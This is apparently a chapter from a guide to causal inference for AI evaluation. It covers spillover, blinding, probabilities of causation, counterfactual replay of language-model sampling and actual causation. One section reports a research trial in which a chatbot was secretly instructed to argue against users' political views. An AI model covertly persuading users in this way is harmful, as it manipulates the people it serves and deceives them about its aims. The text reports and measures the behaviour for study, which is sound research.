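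The researchers instead copied each person's record three times, once for each dosing schedule. They dropped a copy when the person departed from its schedule, and gave more weight to similar people who kept to it. The officially recommended schedule had the lowest risk of infection at first, but by day 120, people who waited one or two weeks longer for their second dose had a 17% lower risk than those who followed it.

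### When one person's treatment affects another

So far, everyone in the town has seen the same notice. Suppose instead that the agent sends it privately to some customers' phones. Those customers fill up early, and the others are more likely to find the pumps dry. The chance of finding them dry might be:

| | Town where nobody gets the notice | Town where half get it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with the notice | – | 10% |
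| Customers without the notice | 5% | 30% |
| Average | 5% | 20% |

This is spillover, in which one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Statisticians also call it "interference", but it has nothing to do with an agent meddling to stay near its baseline. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for such cases:

- The direct effect compares people with and without the treatment in the same group. Here it is 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points.
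- The indirect effect compares untreated people in groups with different shares of treated people. It is 30 − 5 = 25 points.
- The total effect compares treated people in one group with untreated people in the other. It is 10 − 5 = 5 points, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.
- The overall effect compares the averages of the two groups. It is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

These effects separate a person's own treatment from the treatment of others, unlike direct and indirect effects within one causal chain. An ordinary randomised trial in the second town would measure only the direct effect and find that the notice helps people avoid dry pumps. The notice helps them relative to their neighbours, but the town as a whole is worse off, and even the customers who got the notice do worse than if nobody had received it.

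Two-stage randomisation lets researchers estimate all four effects. They first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, such as none or half, and then randomly choose who gets the treatment within each group. The first step makes the groups comparable, and the second makes the treated and untreated people within a group comparable. The method assumes that people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. If drivers from the half-notified town go to the next town for fuel, that town no longer shows what would have happened without the notice.

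Halloran knows of no vaccine trial with this design, but a trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, used it. The researchers assigned villages at random to different doses of the programme, then chose at random which households would receive it. They expected spillover because the programme worked partly through community norms. To keep the analysis manageable, they assumed that the share of treated households in a village matters, but not which ones are treated.

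Researchers can also look for spillover in a single-stage trial, but they have to make more assumptions. From 1985 to 1988, a trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, randomly assigned women and children to a cholera vaccine or a placebo. Many of those eligible didn't take part, so the share of vaccinated people varied between neighbourhoods. *Assessing effects of cholera vaccination in the presence of interference* (Perez-Heydrich, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the data by dividing the 121,982 eligible people into 700 neighbourhoods and weighting people's outcomes to account for recorded differences in who was likely to be vaccinated.

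Perez-Heydrich and colleagues estimated that unvaccinated people had 5.29 fewer cases of cholera per 1,000 person-years in neighbourhoods with 60% coverage than in those with 32% (95% confidence interval 2.61 to 7.96). The direct effect generally shrank as coverage rose, and at high coverage it was no longer statistically significant. The vaccine was probably already protecting the unvaccinated there, but an evaluator who looked only at the direct effect could conclude that it was useless. Nobody assigned coverage at random, so unrecorded differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result.

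### What blinding holds equal

In a blinded trial, participants don't know which treatment they are getting. In a double-blind trial, the researchers treating them don't know either. Halloran's formula for the rate of infection shows why this matters. The rate is

c × p × P,

where c is the number of contacts a person has in a given time, p the chance of infection from a contact with an infectious person, and P the share of people who are infectious. Suppose a vaccine halves p. In a blinded trial, both groups have similar numbers of contacts, so the vaccine halves the rate of infection. In an open trial, vaccinated people may feel safe and have 30% more contacts. Their rate is then 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 times that of the other group, and the measured effectiveness is 35% instead of 50%. Both figures are correct. The blinded trial measures what the vaccine does when behaviour is the same in both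 groups, while the open trial also measures what people do because they know they have had it.

Blinding makes behaviour equal across trial groups, but not necessarily the same as it would be outside the trial. Participants who think they may have had a placebo might be more careful than people who know they are vaccinated, and less careful than people who know they aren't. Blinding also equalises only the reactions that depend on knowing the treatment. *PIONEER 1* was double-blind, with identical-looking tablets, yet rescue medication was far more common in the placebo group because doctors were responding to blood sugar levels. Researchers therefore have to choose an estimand even in a blinded trial.

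Blinding can also help when people decide for themselves whether to take part. A trial in Senegal that Halloran describes randomly assigned 20 villages to influenza vaccine or polio vaccine for children. Because the trial was double-blind, families couldn't base their decision to take part on which vaccine their village had. The researchers could therefore compare children who got the influenza vaccine with children who got the polio vaccine, and compare everyone else across the two groups of villages. In the first year, the total effectiveness against seasonal influenza was 43.6%. The indirect effectiveness was 15.4%, with a confidence interval from −22.0% to 41.3%, so the trial couldn't establish whether unvaccinated people benefited. This design generally can't measure the direct effect, because families chose whether to vaccinate.

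When a vaccine proves effective, researchers may have to offer it to the placebo group, which leaves no unvaccinated group for comparison. If the trial remains blinded, they can still estimate how many people would have fallen ill without the vaccine. They give the vaccine to the placebo group and a placebo to the vaccine group, without telling anyone which they are getting. Suppose the groups are the same size, the vaccine was 90% effective before the switch, and 10 newly vaccinated people then fall ill. Without the vaccine, about 100 of them would have. If 20 people in the original vaccine group fall ill over the same period, their protection has dropped to 80%. If participants learn which group they were in and choose whether to switch, researchers must also account for differences between those who switch and those who don't.

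The fuel notice would be hard to test this way, because it works only if people read it. But when an AI system talks to people, researchers can hide which version of the system each person is using.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this with a chatbot they built. They recruited registered voters from three US states to use the chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

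| Group | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth (1,422 people) | Secretly told to argue against the user's view on basic income when the topic arose naturally | Autumn |
| Control (1,106) | Unmodified | Autumn |
| Single-shot (632) | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, against the user's view on basic income |

The survey asked about basic income before and after this conversation, which gave the researchers two baselines. To measure the hidden persuasion, they compared the stealth group's answers before the conversation with those of the other two groups combined, both of which had used the unmodified chatbot. To measure the open persuasion, they compared the single-shot group's answers after the conversation with the control group's. The control group had also just chatted with a survey bot, so the difference reflects the persuasive conversation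 and not the experience of chatting.

The researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted the vote in the intended direction by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation shifted it by 21. The confidence interval for hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its effect on this question alone could be zero. On an index of three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034, which was just statistically significant in a one-sided test.

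The stealth figure resembles a treatment policy effect because users were free to decide what to talk about, and it includes the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned. The open figure comes from a survey that presented the topic to everyone in the group. It measures how persuasive a chatbot can be once a conversation about basic income begins, but not how often one would begin.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of the hidden instruction, which is still less than a fifth of 0.36. These people form a principal stratum, and the calculation assumes that the instruction could change their views only through conversations containing the argument. People whose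 earlier chats had offered more openings for the topic heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but weren't persuaded any more by it. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the hidden arguments were short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The researchers also changed the platform during the trial. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned, so they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics in all three groups. If they had changed only the stealth group's platform, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the hidden instruction with the effect of reading more about economics. The result therefore applies to a platform that steers users towards economic topics, which probably gave the chatbot more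 chances to bring up basic income than it would have in ordinary use.

The blinding was imperfect. All participants knew when they agreed to take part that they might encounter persuasive material. Those in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. The stealth group was also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, but sent about as many messages as the others during the trial.

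The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave people who disliked the chatbot a reason to stay. A company's ordinary users could leave, and the hidden instruction would then stop reaching them. To measure the instruction's effect on those users, a trial would have to let people quit without losing money and keep surveying them after they left.

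## What can data not settle?

The chatbot trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured how far a hidden instruction moved voters on average. If one voter in the stealth group changed sides on basic income, nobody can tell from the trial whether that person would have done so anyway, and repeating it with a million voters wouldn't help.

### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. As Hammond and colleagues explain, each level requires stricter assumptions than the one below it.

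| Level | Question about the fuel notice | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do customers rush on days with a notice? | Records of past days |
| Intervention | How often would they rush if somebody made the agent post? | An experiment, or knowledge of which variables cause which |
| Counterfactual | Today there was a notice and a rush. Would customers have rushed without the notice? | The rule, including its noise, that fixes how customers react in each situation |

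An experiment answers questions at the second level. If the operator tossed a coin every morning for years to decide whether to post, they would know the rush probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 almost exactly. But the third question compares two actions on the same day, and only one of them can happen.

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. You can prove that it isn't by finding two models that agree with all the data and assumptions but give different answers. The fuel example includes two such models. In one, a single mood governs the town, and the chance that a rush after a notice would have happened anyway is 1/6. In the other, customers' mood after a notice is independent of their mood without one, and the chance is 1/10.

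### Would the rush have happened anyway?

We can find every answer that fits the experiment by sorting days according to how customers would respond in each situation. Let *a* be the share of days on which they would rush in both.

| Type of day | Share of days |
|---|---|
| Rush with or without a notice | a |
| Rush only with a notice | 0.6 − a |
| Rush only without a notice | 0.1 − a |
| Calm with or without a notice | 0.3 + a |

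No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.1, and the experiment does not narrow that range. If a day had both a notice and a rush, it must be one of the first two types, and the notice was necessary for the rush only if the day is the second type. The probability of that is (0.6 − a)/0.6, which lies between 0.83 and 1.

This is the probability of necessity (PN), the probability that an outcome would not have happened without an action, given that both happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, derive its bounds. If the outcome has probability p<sub>1</sub> with the action and p<sub>0</sub> without it, then

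max(0, p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub> ≤ PN ≤ min(p<sub>1</sub>, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>.

The bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without stronger assumptions or more data. For the day with 10 hours of disruption, the bounds imply that the notice made an expected difference of 9 to 10 hours. The single-mood model gives 9 hours, and the independent model gives 9.4.

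The range so far is narrow enough to be useful, but it can be much wider for a weaker notice. If the probability of a rush is 0.5 when the agent posts and 0.4 when it doesn't, the share *a* can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the probability of necessity lies between 0.2 and 1. A court could not determine, even from a perfect experiment, whether the notice "more likely than not" caused the rush. The expected difference in disruption on such a day could be anything from 5.2 to 10 hours.

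When the action raises the risk, the lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>. The bound exceeds one half when the action more than doubles the risk, which is why courts have often used a relative risk of 2 as a threshold. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, points out that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show that causation is unlikely, because the formula gives only a lower bound. The weaker notice, with a relative risk of 1.25, could still have been necessary for every rush that followed it.

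### When the agent picks its own days

These bounds assume exogeneity, also called "no confounding", which means that how customers would respond to a notice or to silence is unrelated to whether the agent posts. Deciding by coin toss whether to post guarantees this. In ordinary use the agent decides when to post, and an investigator will usually be examining a day the agent chose. Tian and Pearl show that without exogeneity, experimental data alone cannot bound the probability of necessity, because the chosen days may be unusual. Records from ordinary use cannot bound it alone either, but combining them with the experimental data can.

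One example is a lawsuit over a patient who took a drug and died. In an invented experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. In records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died and 28 of 1,000 non-users did. The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. The 28 non-users who died already make up 1.4% of the 2,000 patients in the records, so no user would have died without the drug. Both users who died would therefore have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. Applying the formula 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, to the experimental rates gives only 0.125.

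Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers to give an extreme result, but the reasoning also works for milder ones. Suppose that in ordinary use the agent posts the weaker notice on half of all days and tends to choose quiet ones. Customers rush on 30% of the days with a notice and 70% of the days without. This means that 15% of all days have both a notice and a rush, and 35% have a rush without a notice. The experiment showed that customers would rush on 40% of days if there were no notices. That leaves 5% of days on which the agent posted a notice and customers would have rushed anyway. At most a third of the rushes after a notice would therefore have happened without it, so the probability of necessity is at least two-thirds.

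The records help only because the agent's choice of days was connected with how customers would respond. Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that records from a randomised trial would add nothing to the experimental rates.

An analyst can also assume monotonicity, which for the fuel notice means that posting never prevents a rush. That removes the third type of day and fixes the probability of necessity at the lower bound, 0.83 for the original notice and 0.2 for the weaker one. Tian and Pearl set out what each combination of assumptions and data allows:

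| Assumptions | Experiment alone or records alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | Exact value | Exact value |
| Exogeneity | Range | Range |
| Monotonicity | No information | Exact value |
| Neither | No information | Range |

Monotonicity can be partly checked. If it holds, the overall frequency of rushes in ordinary use must lie between the two experimental rates. In the example above, it is 50%, at the top of the 40% to 50% range. Passing this check doesn't prove monotonicity, since a notice warning of queues might still keep a few customers away from the pumps.

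An operator deciding whether to post faces the reverse question of whether a notice would have started a rush on a calm day without one. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. For the original notice it lies between 0.5/0.9 and 0.6/0.9, or 0.56 and 0.67. To use it for a decision this afternoon, the operator must assume that customers' state has not changed since this morning. Tian and Pearl consider such constancy reasonable for a patient's genes or a machine's parts, but less so in an economy, where outside events and other people's behaviour keep changing what each person responds to.

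### Causing a rush or bringing it forward

The probability of necessity also depends on a deadline. Overt rabies killed everyone who developed it in 1860, but they would all have died within 120 years anyway, so over that period rabies was necessary for none of the deaths. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives this example and separates two quantities that textbooks had treated as one. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred by the deadline without the exposure. The etiologic fraction is the share in which the exposure contributed to the disease, even if only by making it start earlier.

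In one hypothetical example, soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 cases would have been expected without the exposure. Perhaps the radiation caused mutations in six people and did nothing to the rest. Or perhaps it brought every case forward by five years, so that six that would have occurred after the 20 years occurred within them. The excess fraction is 0.25 under both explanations, but the etiologic fraction is 0.25 under the first and 1 under the second, because the radiation then contributed to every case. A larger study would leave the same ambiguity. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how radiation causes leukaemia.

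The weaker fuel notice has the same two possible explanations. Customers rush before closing time on 50 of 100 days with a notice, when 40 rushes would be expected without one. The notice may have caused ten extra rushes, or it may have made all 50 happen a few hours earlier.

Greenland and Robins warn against using the excess fraction as a "probability of causation" in compensation cases. A rule that pays only when the excess fraction exceeds 50% would be biased against claimants, because that fraction can be far below the share of people harmed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* also calls it a common fallacy to treat a fraction calculated from disease rates as the probability that an exposure contributed to a case. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring it directly, for example as the average number of healthy years lost, which requires only a good comparison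 group. For the notice, an evaluator could report how much earlier customers rushed on average.

### Reporting a range

Partial identification means reporting the range of answers that the data and accepted assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. The range may narrow if the analyst learns more about each case. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter bounds from other measurements taken in the same studies.

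The weaker notice shows how large the gain can be. Suppose half of all days fall in the harvest season, when farms need fuel.

| | Rush probability with notice | Rush probability without notice | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Rest of the year | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| All days, ignoring the season | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 |

The notice was probably not necessary for a rush during harvest, but it certainly was for a rush at any other time. An investigator who doesn't know the date can still average the two seasons. Nine in ten rushes after a notice happen during harvest, so the probability that the notice was necessary is between 0.2 and 0.3, instead of between 0.2 and 1. Partial knowledge of what causes what can also narrow the range by ruling out some of the models that fit the data. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*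 (2026) develops this approach for cases where nobody can draw the full causal diagram.

With more than two options, calculating the range used to be hard. The standard method needs one variable for each combination of a possible response pattern and a treatment the person might have received. With eight treatments and eight outcomes, that is 8<sup>8</sup> × 8, or about 134 million variables. Shu and Li show that a question about a person's outcomes under two of the eight treatments needs only 32. They also prove that formulas proposed earlier in 2026, which researchers had checked numerically only for three and four values, give sharp bounds for any number of values. An analyst with good data can now compute the range directly, but its width still depends on the case.

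### The recanting witness

Experiments can leave questions about averages open, as well as questions about single cases. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents' later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average of this effect is generally not identifiable from experimental data when the outcome comes more than one time step after the action. Their proof uses the recanting witness criterion, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl published in 2005.

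Take the station manager from the earlier example and change the details slightly. If customers rush on Friday, the tanks are empty on Saturday, which costs 5 hours. The manager also closes the pumps on Saturday after a Friday rush. Closing them costs 5 hours if there is fuel to sell and nothing extra if the tanks are already empty. The notice affects Saturday by two routes:

- notice → Friday's rush → Saturday's disruption
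- notice → Friday's rush → manager's decision → Saturday's disruption

To isolate the manager's part, the analyst builds a mixed world without a notice in which the manager acts as if there had been one. On the first route, Friday must go as it would without the notice, while on the second, the manager must respond to Friday as it would have gone with the notice. Friday's rush is the "witness", and it "recants" because it must take a different value on each route.

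In the mixed world, Saturday has 5 hours of disruption if customers would have rushed on that Friday in either situation. How often that happens depends on *a*, the share of days on which customers would rush either way, and no experiment can measure *a*.

| Rush probability with and without notice | Effect through manager, single mood | Independent moods | No day has a rush either way |
|---|---|---|---|
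| 0.6 and 0.1 | 2.5 hours | 2.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

With the weaker notice, the largest answer is five times the smallest. The operator couldn't settle the answer by also experimenting on the manager, perhaps with false reports of a rush. That would show exactly how the manager reacts, but not how the same Friday would have gone both with and without the notice.

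This problem does not arise for the 3.0 hours that passed through customers in the original example. The two routes share only the notice, and the analyst sets its value on each. One experiment gives the chance of a rush after a notice, and another gives the harm a rush does without a notice. The analyst can combine the results as long as nothing else influences both the rush and the disruption. The problem arises when the effect on one person passes through an event that also affects the outcome in other ways, as is usual once an agent and the people around it have responded to each other a few times.

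### What noise monotonicity assumes about people

Triantafyllou and colleagues restore a single answer by assuming that the noise behind each variable is independent of the noise behind the others, and that every variable satisfies noise monotonicity. Noise monotonicity requires an order for each variable's possible values such that, in any given situation, a higher noise number never leads to an earlier value.

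This model divides a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch for each option, in the chosen order, with each stretch as long as its option's probability. A person's noise is a point on the line, and the person chooses the option whose stretch contains that point. In a new situation, the stretches change length but the point stays where it is. In the fuel customers example, this is the model in which a single mood affects everyone in the town.

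With two options, this assumption means that if notices make rushes more likely overall, no customer would rush without a notice but stay calm after one. With more options the assumption is stronger, because people must keep their places in a single ranking across every situation. That might be reasonable for how much fuel someone buys, but much less so for a clinician's choice among eight combinations of drugs and ventilation, which have no obvious order.

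The order can determine the answer completely. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four categories, which become a fuel customer's choices here:

| Choice | Probability without notice | Probability with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until tomorrow | 0.25 | 0 |
| Top up | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Take the bus | 0.30 | 0.25 |
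| Fill the tank | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A customer topped up when there was no notice, and we want to know what that customer would have done after one. If the choices stand on the line in the table's order, the customer's point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. With a notice, "take the bus" covers exactly that stretch, so the customer would certainly have taken the bus. If the last two choices trade places, the customer would certainly have filled the tank. Both models reproduce every probability in the table.

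Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, for any order an analyst picks, some noise-monotonic model fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so no record of behaviour could distinguish between these models. Their later paper on dividing effects says that noise monotonicity restricts only the counterfactuals, not the observed behaviour.

A wrong order of moves distorted the researchers' estimates in the network of six agents, where the correct order was up, down, straight. The researchers took 500 runs in which the agents failed to spread out evenly and found 854 alternative actions that would probably have prevented the failure. They then estimated the effects of these actions through different groups of agents, using the correct order and several wrong ones. Exactly reversing the correct order distorted the estimates little, which makes sense because the reversed order still pairs up the same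 choices across situations.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the right order but misjudged how often each agent moved at random. Errors of up to 5 percentage points still gave fairly good estimates. An evaluator can reduce that kind of error by watching the agents for longer, but more watching would not reveal a wrong order. Several orders gave similar results in the sepsis simulator, which is reassuring for that simulator, but the example of the customer who topped up shows why an evaluator should repeat the check in each new setting.

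### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

In the first model above, the customer switches from topping up to taking the bus, even though the notice makes taking the bus less likely and leaves topping up as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag find such results unintuitive and propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes them. Under this condition, a person can switch to another option only if the new situation multiplies that option's probability by a larger factor than the probability of the option they chose. Here the notice multiplies the probability of topping up by 1, of taking the bus by 0.83, and of filling the tank by 2.5. The customer could therefore have topped up anyway or filled the tank, but not taken the bus.

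Unlike noise monotonicity, stability doesn't require the options to be ordered, but it doesn't determine how likely the customer is to switch either. Oberst and Sontag get a number by using a particular model that satisfies stability, the Gumbel-max model. It gives each option a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a fixed Gumbel distribution, and the option with the highest score is chosen. Over many draws, each option is chosen as often as its probability implies. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst goes through abduction, action and prediction as before, with these random numbers as the noise.

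| Model | What the customer would have done after a notice |
|---|---|
| Ordered line, bus before filling the tank | Taken the bus (100%) |
| Ordered line, filling the tank before bus | Filled the tank (100%) |
| Gumbel-max | Topped up anyway (77%) or filled the tank (23%) |

With only two options, the Gumbel-max model and the single-mood model both give a 1/6 chance that a rush would have happened anyway, because stability implies monotonicity in that case.

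Oberst and Sontag designed their method to help doctors review medical decisions. It finds past patients whose outcomes would probably have been very different under a treatment policy learned by an AI, so that doctors can examine their records. Different models of the noise give the same average gain from the policy but can give different answers about which patients would have benefited. This does limited damage if a doctor then checks the chart to see whether the prediction is plausible. It would matter far more if a hospital used the same numbers to decide whose death the AI could have prevented. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test assumptions about the noise, and they choose theirs because it fits causal intuition.

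### Replaying the model but not the people

An operator can control the noise in a language model's output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the program uses the Gumbel-max method, the operator can save the random numbers, change the prompt, and run the model again with the same numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this procedure, which needs very little extra memory. If nobody saved the random numbers behind a text, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can draw numbers that are consistent with it.

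This lets us work out what the agent would have written, which we can't do for customers' responses. But the answer depends on how the program draws its tokens. A program that placed all tokens on an ordered line would write each text as often as one using the Gumbel-max method, but replaying its noise could give different counterfactuals, as with the customer who topped up. An investigator should therefore replay the method the agent used. If the agent used a method other than Gumbel-max, a Gumbel-max replay is only one of several possible models.

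The replay also favours the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual text than it would be in a fresh run. In the table above, the customer who topped up does so again with probability 0.77, although only 25% of customers top up after a notice. This helps when producing a close variant of a text, but it can mislead when the token stands for an action, because a changed prompt may change what the token means. If an agent answered "yes" to "Should I post the notice?", the replay makes "yes" more likely even when the question becomes "Should I stay silent?"

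*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise behind the original piece, which gives a similar piece at a different level. But if a student wrote the original, no program drew random numbers for it. The new version therefore shows what a language model would write under an assumption about the noise, and the student may have written something different.

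Most investigations of an agent's effects involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a line in the fuel agent's instructions caused Friday's rush. She deletes the line, replays the saved noise, and finds that the agent would have stayed silent. That part of the answer is certain, provided the replay reproduces the agent's real sampling method and everything it read that day. The customers' responses can't be replayed. If the agent's choice of days was unrelated to the customers' mood, the probability that the rush would not have happened without the line is between 0.83 and 1 for the original notice, and between 0.2 and 1 for the weaker one.

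## How is an outcome divided among several actors?

Suppose the investigator also learns that a station manager had the same notice ready and would have posted it five minutes later if the fuel agent had not. Customers would have reacted the same way, so the agent's notice made a difference of zero hours. The agent was replaceable, but it was still the one that posted the notice.

### Would it have happened anyway?

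An outcome can be bound to happen in two different ways, which Halpern (2014) illustrates in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. In the first example, an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have shattered it.

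Under the "but-for" test used by courts, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. No act in either story meets this condition, yet most people would say that the match and the lightning both caused the fire, and that Suzy alone broke the bottle.

The manager with a notice ready is like Billy. If the manager and the agent had posted at the same moment, and either notice alone would have started the rush, they would be like the match and the lightning. An investigator needs evidence to tell these cases apart, such as a log of which notice customers opened. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes that, when evidence is missing, a possible cause should be treated as preempted only if something independent supports that conclusion.

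### The NESS test

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which identifies causes without considering what would have happened otherwise. An event passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the other conditions in the set were not enough by themselves.

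This works well for the fire. The lightning alone was enough to start it, and removing the lightning leaves the set empty, so the lightning is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the match.

The bottle case is harder, because Billy's accurate throw also looks sufficient. Wright discussed a similar case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. He argued that the poison causes the death only if Pamela is alive when it takes effect. Halpern objects that the test doesn't require this condition. If Pamela drinks the tea, she ends up dead whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect, so the poisoned tea is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

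Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers this by applying the test to each link in a structural causal model. Suzy's throw was enough to make her rock hit the bottle, and the hit was enough to break it. Billy's chain would have to run through his rock hitting the bottle, which never happened. This version gets both stories right, but Beckers finds another where it fails. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, her not throwing is part of what allowed his rock to hit, so the test counts it as a cause of the breakage. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition that an event counts as a cause only if its alternative would not have produced the same outcome by the same route or part of it.

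### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the counterfactual question but change what stays fixed when they ask it. Their definition of actual causation has several versions. The simplest comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*:

1. Check that the event and the outcome both happened.
2. Choose any other facts about what actually happened, and hold them fixed.
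3. Change the event. If the outcome disappears, the event is a cause, provided that it contains no superfluous parts.

We can show that Suzy broke the bottle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, nothing would have hit the bottle and it would have stayed whole. No choice of facts to hold fixed shows that Billy broke it, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

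In the forest, the lightning really did strike, so holding actual facts fixed can't make the fire depend on the match alone. Only changing both prevents the fire, so under this version the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Earlier versions also let the analyst imagine that the lightning hadn't struck, which makes the match and the lightning each a full cause. Those versions include an extra condition to keep Billy from counting as a cause.

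| Test | Match and lightning | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS, link by link | Both are causes | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, earlier versions | Both are causes | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 version | Each is part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives another causal version of the NESS test, and this version agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition on every example in Halpern and Pearl's paper.

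For the fuel notice, we hold fixed the fact that the manager posted nothing. Customers then have no notice to read without the agent's, so the average effect of the agent's notice is again 6.2 hours instead of zero. This comparison world is odd, because the manager never posts the notice they were about to post. It describes how Friday's disruption came about, but it would be a poor forecast of what would happen in a town without the agent.

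The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and both are causes under the earlier versions. Halpern compares this to a trial over which of two gunmen killed someone, where a lawyer needs a fact that differs between the two accounts, such as which side the bullet entered.

Even a complete set of equations may not be enough to identify the causes of an outcome. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote was enough for the victim to survive, so the equations are the same as for the fire. Yet few people would say that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern therefore ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and ignores comparison worlds that aren't at least as normal as the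 actual one. This excludes a world with poison and no antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. However, an analyst can rule out almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking. Halpern suggests basing the ranking on how often things happen, on moral rules and on accepted conventions.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the earlier versions, every vote for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the result was 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two with a degree of responsibility,

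1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event in question. If the vote was 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If it was 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive and each has a degree of 1.

The match and the lightning each get 1/2. Billy gets 0, because he isn't a cause. Suzy gets 1/2 if the analyst has to imagine that Billy didn't throw, and 1 if the analyst may imagine that he threw and missed. The fuel agent's value similarly depends on whether the analyst may assume that the manager, who was ready to post, would have stayed silent.

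These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the other, so they are not shares of a whole. They also depend on what the other actors could have done. Suppose one voter controls a block of eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If voters can't split their blocks, the smaller voter's degree is 0. If they can, it is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives, such as counting how many of the larger voter's possible splits would make the smaller voter decisive, which gives 3/8 in the example with eight and three votes.

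A pollution case that Wright discussed has a similar problem. One factory discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory can only discharge all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause. But if the first could have discharged 4 units instead, the second is a cause, because those 4 units would have been harmless alone and harmful when added to the second factory's 13.

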